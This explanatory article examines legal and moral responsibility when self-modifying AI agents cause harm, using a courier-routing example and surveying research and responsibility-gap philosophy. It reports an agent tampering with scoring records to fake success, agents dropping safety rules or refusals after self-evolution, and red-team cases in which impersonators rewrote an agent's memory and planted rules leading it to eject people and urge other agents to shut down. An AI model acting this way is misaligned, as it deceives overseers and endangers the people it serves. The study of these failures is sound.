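# Responsibility and liability when a self-modified AI system causes harm

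## What does it mean for an AI system to modify itself, and for someone to be liable?

Liability for self-modifying AI concerns who is responsible, and who must pay, when an AI system that has changed itself since its release causes harm. Some systems can now change their own behaviour by editing their starting instructions, the notes they keep, the programs they run and, in recent research, their underlying model. Law and moral philosophy usually trace a harm to somebody's choice. A system that rewrites itself adds a step between the choices of the people who built or bought it and what it did.

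Suppose a courier company plans its van routes with an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks over many steps. The agent starts each day by reading a text file of rules that came with the software. One rule allots six minutes to each stop, and another keeps vans off school streets before nine in the morning. Overnight the agent reviews a week of late deliveries and edits the file to allot four minutes to each stop and allow school streets when they save time. Nobody at the company reads the change. At twenty to nine the next morning, a driver hurrying to keep to the schedule turns into a school street and hits a cyclist.

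The text file is an *instruction file*. The overnight edit is a *self-modification*, a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code, weights or training process. The *baseline version* is the agent as its maker released it, with the cautious rules, and *drift* is the growing difference between its behavior and that of the changed system. There is a *responsibility gap* if the injury seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. There is a *liability gap* if the cyclist cannot legally recover the hospital bill and lost wages from anyone. Either gap can exist without the other, since an insurer may pay for a crash that was nobody's fault, and a company that plainly deserves blame may have gone bankrupt.

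### What can change

Researchers often call such systems self-evolving agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines one as an agent that modifies its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, with the explicit aim of performing better in future. The aim matters less for liability, because a change that improves nothing can still cause harm. For example, an agent that misreads a complaint and saves the error to its memory can later send a van down the wrong street.

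Text is the easiest part of an AI system to change. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent, keeps the agent's character, operating rules and notes in plain text files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default character file, ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve" and includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. *Memory Dashboard* (2026), from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, lists 707 edits to text files by three OpenClaw agents over 22 days, or more than ten per agent per day. Of these, 71 were to the file for long-term memory. The total includes essays and daily logs, so it overstates how often the agents rewrote their own rules, but an owner checking for rule changes would have had to look through all the edits.

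An edit to an instruction file lasts until somebody edits the file again. If an old copy exists, anyone with access can compare it with the current text, and undoing the edit takes seconds. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes advice to put the agent's folder under version control, which preserves earlier versions of each file, but an owner who ignores the advice may have nothing to restore.

Memory is also plain text, but it is harder to judge. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a reviewer can see what an agent stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Notes also remain after the rules that prompted them are gone. The courier company might restore its six-minute rule but leave in place a month of notes favouring fast routes. In a small test in the paper, about two-thirds of a shift in behaviour remained after a similar restoration.

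AI systems can also change their tools and code. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that installed a bridge to an email service, and that wrote a start-up script after a restart had wiped out parts of their browser. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports more limited success with agents from the same group. Setting up email took a good deal of human help, and reliable self-configuration was "the exception rather than the norm". Many of these changes were therefore made partly by the agent and partly by a researcher. Some research systems go further and edit the program that runs them. Gao and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own Python code.

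A new tool stays until someone removes it. It appears in a list of installed software, but a package's name reveals little about what the agent can now do. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a coding agent that installs an arbitrary package gains every action the package can perform, so the approved scope no longer describes the running agent. Removing the package is simple, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it.

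A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and training settings, then used ordinary fine-tuning to turn these into lasting weight changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) had models change their weights without training. They gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs, and they blocked every training tool. One of the model's edits raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The version with nine billion parameters went ahead with an edit that cut its accuracy from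 47.5% to zero, despite the evidence from its own tests.

A change to a model's weights lasts as long as the file that stores them. Anyone with the old and new files can list exactly which numbers changed, but the list shows almost nothing about how the model will behave. People can undo the change only if they have kept the old weights or a record of the edit. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, took a similar model through five rounds of self-editing and stored each accepted edit as a short program and a compact set of weight changes, which a person can inspect or reverse. The model did not control which edits were accepted, because each edit had to raise its score on 500 problems that it could not read. Both models were tested on mathematics in a laboratory, not used for real work such as planning deliveries.

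The last kind of self-modification changes the process that produces the next model. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, which means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. A mistake at this stage passes into the successor and every copy of it. Outsiders cannot see the mistake, and reversing it may require training the model again. Responsibility may nevertheless be clearest for this deepest kind of change, because a company still decides to release the result, whereas no person decided on the courier's four-minute rule, even though anyone who opened the file could read it.

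Tallam tries to put numbers on the comparison. Each layer of a system gets a score between 0 and 1 for how often it changes (μ), how strongly it affects what comes after (c), how reversible it is (r) and how observable it is (o). The burden of governing that layer is then

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where the 0.05 keeps the result from exploding when a layer is almost invisible.

| What changes | μ | c | r | o | Burden g |
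|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The scores are Tallam's own illustrative guesses, and the low reversibility of weights is open to dispute. If an operator stores every edit, as Zhang and Li did, r might be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the burden would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, well below that of memory. Robotics seems to be moving toward reversible changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) finds that changes after deployment increasingly go into small, reversible modules and leave the main weights unchanged. Whoever sets up a system therefore partly chooses how hard its changes are to undo, and that choice is relevant when a court asks whether they took reasonable care.

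### Whose change is it?

Many changes in an agent's behaviour are not self-modifications. If the software company had sent out the four-minute rule as an overnight update, the company would have chosen it. If a manager at the courier had typed it in, that would be an operator's customisation, chosen by the manager. If a stranger had broken into the computer and altered the file, that would be tampering, and few people would blame anyone else.

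In real cases, it is harder to say who modified the system. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, someone posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. Bau Lab's copies of the agent's memory file from that day show that the agent overwrote its own long-term memory with content the attacker controlled, including a new name, Amber. A record of who wrote to the file would name the agent, although the content came from an outsider. Ordinary self-edits raise the same doubt to a lesser degree. A software developer who uses a template to tell the agent that the file is its own to evolve has asked for changes without choosing any of them, and an operator who leaves the template unchanged has at least accepted this.

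Changing a plan within one task is not self-modification. An agent that reroutes one van around a closed road still has the same rules the next morning. Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if the change has a persistent effect on its behaviour. For robots, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop, running over milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts with a fixed policy and memory, from a slow loop, running over hours to months, in which accumulated experience changes them. However, an update made during a task can also count as self-modification if it persists. Gao and colleagues describe some systems that update their weights mid-task. One method keeps the update and another resets the weights afterwards, so only the system that keeps the update has modified itself in the sense used here.

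### The parties

The *model developer* trains the language model. The *agent-software developer* builds the program that connects the model to files, tools and schedules, and in the courier's case also wrote the original rules. The *operator*, here the courier company, runs the system and sets its permissions. EU law calls a professional operator a deployer. The *user* gives the agent its tasks, and is perhaps a dispatcher who told it to reduce late deliveries. The *injured third party* is the cyclist, who has no contract with any of them and never agreed to the risk.

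One person or company can fill several of these roles. Each agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues had an "owner" who configured it, controlled its permissions and gave it work, so operator and user were the same person. The models came from separate developers. Some agents ran on Claude Opus, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers, and others on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, which limits what it can do about later changes.

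Each party can offer a defence. The model developer's weights never changed, the software company shipped the six-minute rule, and nobody at the courier company wrote or approved the new one. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem in general terms: agents are becoming distributed systems whose parts may have different designers, owners and operators, none of whom directly determines what the parts do.

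### Senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the crash may mean different things. *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome, as the edited rule, the driver's speed and perhaps a parked lorry did. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, which on most accounts requires that a person knew or should have known what might happen and had some control over it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a learning machine causes harm, there can be nobody who meets both conditions.

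*Answerability* means owing an explanation. The courier's managers might owe the cyclist an account of how a routing program came to rewrite its own safety rules, even if everyone agreed afterwards that the managers were not to blame. *Legal liability* means that a court can order someone to pay compensation or, in a criminal case, can punish them. Courts sometimes make blameless people pay, and much blameworthy conduct breaks no law.

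The agent was certainly one of the causes. Whether it could be more than a cause is a separate dispute, but Shapira and colleagues use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and current law mostly does the same. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent cannot owe a duty, so any duty has to pass to someone else.

### The basic legal concepts

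*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The cyclist might argue that a careful courier company would have had a person approve every change to the routing rules, or that a careful software company would have prevented the agent from changing the rule about school streets. The claim would then depend largely on what the company could have foreseen. A developer who invites the agent, through a template, to edit its own instructions would struggle to call an edit unforeseeable, though the content of a particular edit may still have surprised the developer.

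*Product liability* is the liability of those who make or supply a defective product for the harm it causes. When an agent has modified itself, it is hard to say whether the defective product is the version the company sold or the version running when the harm occurred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises the revised EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers defects that arise from learning after deployment.

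*Strict liability* is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. Product liability is often strict. Under strict liability, the cyclist would have to show that the routing software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The software company could not avoid liability by proving that its engineers had been diligent.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, typically an employer for an employee at work. If the driver was careless, the courier company pays, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The cyclist's easiest claim in this version of the case therefore hardly involves the AI. If a self-driving van replaced the driver, the cyclist would lose that claim, because an AI agent is not an employee and has committed no wrong of its own for which an employer could be liable.

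*Causation* links the defendant's conduct or product to the harm. A court normally asks whether the crash would have happened anyway, for instance because the driver would have sped under the six-minute rule too. It also asks whether the connection is close enough to make liability fair. A defendant may argue that the agent's unexpected edit broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the injury. A California statute, AB 316, limits one form of this argument. *Acting with AI* (2026) summarises the statute as preventing a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The cyclist must still prove the rest of the case.

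The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a civil claim it usually lies with the injured person, who must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. The cyclist must therefore show that the rule changed, when it changed, and that the van would otherwise have been somewhere else. The evidence is on the courier company's computer or the software company's servers, and may no longer exist if nobody kept the old file.

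## How far do systems drift from their design when they change themselves?

Researchers usually measure drift by giving the baseline version and the changed system the same test and comparing the scores. Many of these tests consist of requests that a safe model should decline, such as a request for malicious software, and the *refusal rate* is the share the model declines. The courier company would never send such requests, so a lower refusal rate is better evidence that someone could misuse an agent than that the agent will cause an accident on an ordinary delivery round. A few experiments also test ordinary work.

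### Safety losses during routine work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that updated their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of steps in which an agent handles a task). They use "misevolution" to mean self-change that goes wrong in unintended ways.

To study changes to weights, researchers ran safety tests on models before and after the models trained themselves on problems of their own making. Every model became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers also trained two small models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and saw safety fall gradually. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites.

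Self-evolution seems to reduce refusal rates by a fairly regular amount. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families started with refusal rates of 96–99% and ended at about 70–75% after 500 steps, under either of two self-evolution methods. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. Neither method included a constraint to protect safety, so a developer who adds one might see a smaller drop.

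Memory can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Shao and colleagues had a large coding agent work through a set of real software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. When they then gave it harmful coding requests along with those notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Another of their memory experiments is closer to the courier's situation. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, an agent saw a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then answered a new request. No model made an unsafe choice without the record, but with it, leading models chose whatever had received good feedback, against the interests of the customer or the business, in more than 60% of cases. One model told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. The 60% figure doesn't show how often this happens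 in practice, because the researchers built the records to contain a tempting shortcut.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, between those rounds the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

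A search program tried 20 rounds of changes to an agent's workflow for writing code. The winning design produced three answers and selected one. This seemingly harmless selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could do more damage when the request was harmful.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (coding strategies) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
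| Memory (past feedback) | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each repair was a single instruction, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. The repairs helped, but no agent returned to its starting level. The workflow agent had accepted most harmful requests even before anything changed.

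In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a flaw in the tool would matter. Across eight models, agents carried out 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. There was no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, so we can't tell how much of the danger came from reusing the tool.

The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, but adding an instruction to check for safety first raised this to 69.0%. A developer who had left out such a simple precaution would struggle to argue that they could have done nothing.

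### Did the changes cause the failures?

A lower average score doesn't show that a particular update caused a particular failure, because the same agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the misevolution study and tries to solve the problem by pairing each self-changing agent with a twin that cannot change.

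Their agents work as personal assistants to a fictional person, with access to the person's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each sequence, an agent does five ordinary tasks, receives feedback, and may edit either its instruction files, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then freeze it and give both twins five tasks that test safety. They ran the 48 sequences, which contain 480 tasks, on three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna). None of the tasks involves an attacker.

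The self-changing agents completed more of the later tasks than their twins in every comparison except one. They also had safety failures in every comparison, while the twins stayed safe. In one example, an agent wrote itself a rule in response to feedback on an early task. The rule was useful for that task but later led the agent to disclose access information that the recipient did not need.

The unchanged twins' perfect record is partly a result of the method. Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that an unchanged agent had passed, then reworded the tasks up to five times to look for cases where the changed agent failed and its twin did not. Language models also judged the results. The study is good evidence that an agent's own edits can cause harm in ordinary work, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

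The twin method could also help after an accident, by answering a question close to the one a court asks about causation. If a courier company had kept the baseline version of its routing agent, it could run both versions on the same morning's deliveries and see whether the baseline would also have sent the van down the school street.

*DoppelVet* (2026) estimates how often harmful changes occur in one test system, a program that updated itself for ten generations, with each accepted version replacing the last. With monitoring and rollback switched off, 47.41% of runs accepted at least one harmful update. The program became less safe at some point in 30.39% of runs, but was still less safe at the end in only 7.76%. In most runs where the program became less safe, the last version no longer showed the problem. An investigator who examined only the latest version might therefore find nothing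 wrong, even if the system had been dangerous when the accident happened.

Comparing each proposed version with its predecessor before accepting it cut the share of runs with a harmful update to 0.86%, while still letting through about 90% of the safe updates. The same method scored 0.97 at separating harmful from harmless cases in one set of tests, but only 0.69 in a set about retail tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A careful operator would have good reason to make such comparisons, but not to rely on them alone.

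### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after an older theoretical idea, a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one. The underlying language model stays the same, and the agents cannot change the rules for choosing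 parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison systems did worse, one in which the agent that made the changes never improved and one that kept only the latest working version. These scores come from models that are now old, and the improvement matters more here than the scores themselves.

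The researchers wanted most of this drift. For example, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. That last change closely resembles the workflow that cut refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they scored them only on coding, which would not have revealed a similar fall in refusals.

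The researchers did find cheating. In a separate run, the goal was to fix a fault in which the model made up the results of tools it had never used. One agent earned a perfect score after only two changes by tampering with the records that the scoring program relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The fault remained. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them. The researchers caught this case by reading the change itself, but a company that looked only at scores would have picked this agent as its best. A modification log that the agent can alter would have the same weakness.

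### Undoing a change

Tallam argues that restoring an old version often fails to reverse drift because an agent has five layers and people tend to restore only the one they can read. The layers are the model's original training, its later training in how to behave, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. The developer settles the two kinds of training before release, and the agent may be able to alter the rest. A change in one layer can spread to others. For example, a new self-description affects what the agent stores in memory, and those memories may later become training data.

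Tallam tested this with two self-descriptions, one careful and one decisive. An agent using the decisive description also built up memories from conversations with users who wanted quick answers. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place. A second model rated the answers to five difficult workplace problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch, from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The careful agent scored 2.0, the decisive agent with memories scored 7.0, and the restored agent scored 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

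(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam wrote the new self-description, so the agent changed only its memory, and the users had explicitly asked it to remember that they preferred speed. The experiment did not include an agent that kept the careful description throughout. Such an agent might have stored the same notes and become just as hasty. The result does support the narrower claim that restoring an instruction file without clearing the memory may not restore the behaviour.

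A second trial used models from two companies and measured how far the wording and meaning of their answers moved from those of an unchanged agent. Nearly 80% of the shift in meaning remained after the old description was restored. However, the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam accepts that almost any extra text might have moved the answers as much, and that the trial cannot show that memory was the cause. A version with the memory cleared would have helped to separate the two explanations.

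*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repair fixes everything that grew out of the original error, or whether it lasts once the agent starts changing again. An operator who repairs an agent and switches it back on therefore has little evidence for deciding how long to monitor it.

### Persistent agents in a live setting

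In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and a shared chat server.

Several of the failures left lasting changes. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after the researcher approved a reset, it wiped its own email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. In another case, Ash was asked to watch a file for changes and started two background programs with no stopping point. A researcher also told two agents to respond to each other's messages. They kept going for at least nine days, and one set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

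The most awkward case for record-keeping involved a "constitution" for the chat server. An outsider persuaded Ash to help write it and save a link to it in Ash's memory file. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added rules that led Ash to remove people from the server and try to get other agents to shut down. Ash's rules could change without any edit to its own files, and a history of those files would have shown only that Ash had saved a link.

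Some changes were for the better. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file and warned another agent, Mira, which had agreed to the same request. Mira then said it would refuse such requests from that researcher in future. Agents also resisted many attempts to plant instructions in disguised text and images.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures were possible, and did not estimate how common they are. People started most of the agents' actions, often to cause trouble. The study therefore shows more about what outsiders can make an agent do to itself than about how an agent drifts when left alone. MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a programmer, was not part of any such experiment.

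The researchers do not settle on who was responsible for the lost email setup. The candidates they list are the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers who allowed the agent software unrestricted control of the computer, and the company that trained the model. They note that psychology, philosophy and law would each approach the question differently. Their one firm demand is that those who build and deploy agents say what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

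### Kinds of harm and particular acts

Whether someone should have foreseen a harm depends on whether they had to foresee only the *kind of harm* or also the *particular act* that caused it. A courier company, for example, knows that some of its vans will probably have collisions this year, so it buys insurance and trains its drivers, although it cannot predict which van will crash or on which street.

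By late 2026, a careful developer could predict several kinds of drift. A model that trains itself for performance alone will probably refuse fewer harmful requests. An agent that learns from ratings may find ways to raise them that harm the customer, and a rule that it learns in one task may do harm in another. Restoring the agent's instructions may not restore its behaviour. The fall in refusals is the best supported of these predictions because it appeared across several models and training methods. The others rest more on cases that researchers constructed, which are enough to put a developer on notice but not to estimate the risk. Part of this was foreseeable even before the misevolution study, since Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on ordinary, harmless content made a model less safe.

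Particular acts are much harder to predict. Probably nobody would have guessed that Ash would disable its own email to protect a stranger's secret, or that one refund would change how an agent treated every later customer. Chance also matters, since the same tasks can lead an agent to write a harmful rule on one run and nothing on another. A developer who knew the *DoppelVet* figures could expect about half of such unmonitored runs to accept a harmful update, but couldn't predict which ones.

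Many precautions against drift don't require predicting the particular act. An operator can compare each new version with the last, repeat safety tests after updates, clear the memory when restoring the instructions, and keep the most important rules in a file that the agent cannot edit. A developer who skipped these precautions could not excuse the omission because the particular failure was bizarre.

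The harder disputes will be about how to describe the harm. A harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough ("the agent might cause an accident") and unforeseeable if described narrowly enough ("the agent will send a van down this street at twenty to nine"). For the courier, a description in between seems fairer, such as that an agent that reviews only late deliveries may drop safety rules that slow deliveries. Anyone who read the instruction file with that risk in mind could have picked out both rules the agent changed. The software company was better placed to know the research on drift, while the courier company was better placed to know that its agent was learning only from late deliveries.

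## Does self-modification leave nobody morally responsible?

Philosophers were debating this question before language models existed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. Most machines come with a manual that describes how they will behave, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the maker. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

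Matthias thinks that machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. When a machine changes its own rules during use, its maker and its operator lose that knowledge and control.
3. Nobody else has them either.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine then does.

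Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the argument is much weaker where the law imposes strict liability.

One of his examples is an office tower elevator that keeps adjusting its own settings to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed since the sale, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented that wait. Engineers might prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the proof wouldn't rule out a long wait on a particular occasion.

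In another example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own way of walking. It finds that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

In both examples only the particular act is a surprise, since elevators sometimes make people wait and a robot that runs around a home may well hit a child. If knowing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, the maker did know, and step 2 fails. If a responsible person must have known the particular act, step 1 excuses far too many people, including a man who fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit.

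Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not help answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. He seems to dismiss such knowledge too quickly. Drivers and surgeons also know their risks only as rough frequencies, and we blame them if they ignore those risks.

In 2004, Matthias called the responsibility gap "ever-widening" because people were coming to depend on learning machines while programmers were losing control of them. He described this loss of control as a scale. A traditional programmer writes every line, the designer of a neural network cannot read what it has learned, and the designer of a program that evolves other programs "creates a machine that programs itself". Self-modifying AI is therefore at the far end of the scale.

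The courier's agent doesn't fit neatly on that scale, though. Matthias was less worried about older AI systems that stored their knowledge as written rules, because people could inspect and correct the rules at any time. An instruction file is also a set of written rules. Although the model that wrote the four-minute rule is as opaque as any neural network, the rule itself is in plain English.

### What self-modification adds

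A language model is hard to predict even if it never changes. Self-modification might make this worse in two ways. It might produce harms for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility, or it might only make the responsible person harder to find. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related proposal to replace the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

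The developer cannot test the version that causes the harm, because the change comes after release. But the operator gets a chance to inspect the change, which it would not have had with a fixed but opaque model. The four-minute rule was in a readable file for hours before the van left the depot. A late change like this moves control from the developer to the operator. It widens the responsibility gap in principle only if it takes effect before anyone could reasonably check it, or if a check would reveal little, as with weights, and even then somebody chose to run a system that works that way.

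Changes also build on earlier changes. In the *DoppelVet* test, about 47% of unmonitored runs accepted at least one harmful update within ten generations. If every update carried the same independent risk *p*, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.47

and *p* is about 6%. An operator who allows one more update takes a fairly small risk, while one who leaves the system alone for ten generations takes a risk of nearly one in two. By then, what the operator knew about the original version may be of little use. This does widen the gap in principle, because a person can start with adequate knowledge and lose it without doing anything. But a long series of changes also gives the operator more occasions to look, and leaving the system running for another week is a new decision each time. Looking may not be enough, since the customer-service agent described earlier behaved well for 50 rounds before a single refund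 changed it.

Finally, a self-modifying system may erase the evidence of how it changed, for example by overwriting its old instructions. This mostly makes the responsible person harder to find. If a manager saw the four-minute rule and ignored it, the manager is to blame whether or not a copy of the file survives. An operator may also be at fault for choosing not to keep copies. However, if being responsible means being able to explain what happened, losing the evidence may leave nobody responsible.

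### War crimes and the four gaps

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives a more extreme version of the argument, in which an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine hasn't malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they don't justify it. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime.

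Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft is a better candidate, since officers are responsible for artillery shells that miss. But an army buys such a weapon because it can choose its own targets, and the officer becomes less responsible as the machine makes more of the choice itself. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could hold the machine responsible.

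Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical conclusions. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with responsibility. Sparrow thinks that respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for each death, so it is wrong to fight with weapons that typically make this impossible.

The comparison with parents is less convincing for a routing agent. Sparrow has in mind a machine with something like its own desires and values, and he leaves open whether any machine will be like that. The courier's agent was trying to reduce late deliveries, a goal the company had given it. Parents also have no right to read and correct an adult child's memories, whereas an operator can open the agent's files every morning. The comparison would fit better if the agent had rewritten its goals as well as its methods, and if nobody could have changed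 them back.

Both arguments are mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four connected gaps, with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted or prevented a van's turn into a school street |
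| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for what happened | The managers cannot tell the cyclist why the rule changed |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council plans its minibus routes with the same agent, and only the supplier's engineers understand it |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | The software company and the courier each assume that the other is reading the edits |

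Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this problem can arise without a machine that learns. In a large bureaucracy, many small contributions can add up to a bad outcome that nobody was in a position to foresee or prevent. Learning systems add to this older problem.

One gap can also help close another. If the courier's managers should have realised that reading the edits was their job, their failure to do so is a gap in active responsibility, but it is also the kind of fault that seemed to be missing in the culpability gap. Many accidents with self-modifying agents will probably look like accidents that nobody could have controlled, because the people who could have controlled the system never took on the task.

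### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we still blame the driver for deciding to drink before driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because we trace responsibility for an uncontrolled act back to an earlier choice that the person did control. The courier's managers had no control over the turn at twenty to nine, but they had earlier let the agent edit its own rules, given it only late deliveries to learn from, and assigned nobody to read the results.

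Matthias allows for this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning in the manual. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main one for a self-modifying system, because somebody usually gave the system permission to change, and an investigator can identify and judge that choice.

However, knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone to blame for the result. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who knows that tourists sometimes get mugged, takes sensible precautions and gets mugged anyway. The traveller is not responsible for the mugging. The example is slightly unfair, because the traveller is the victim and a criminal is plainly to blame, but the same is true of a careful driver who knows that any journey might end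 in a crash. For someone to be to blame, their earlier decision must also have been unreasonable, given the size of the risk, the benefit and the available precautions.

Tracing therefore works well for the original courier case, where the managers took no precautions. It also shows that Matthias's conclusion is too broad, since a machine that changes its own rules does not automatically excuse the people who allowed it to. But if the operator was careful and the decision was reasonable, nobody is to blame under tracing. So the culpability gap still exists, but it is much narrower than Matthias supposed.

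### Denying the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. On his view, when the first person we consider lacked control, we still ask who can explain, apologise or put things right, and we adjust our expectations as we learn how a machine behaves. Critics reply that he underestimates how badly AI may strain those practices.

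Johannes Himmelreich, who also denies the gap, has written about robots in war, where the premise about control is easy to challenge. A commander who decides whether to send a robot into a village has a good deal of control over whether villagers die, even without choosing whom it shoots. An operator who can switch off self-modification has similar control. This only partly answers Matthias, because people can make only limited use of their control over an outcome they have no reason to expect.

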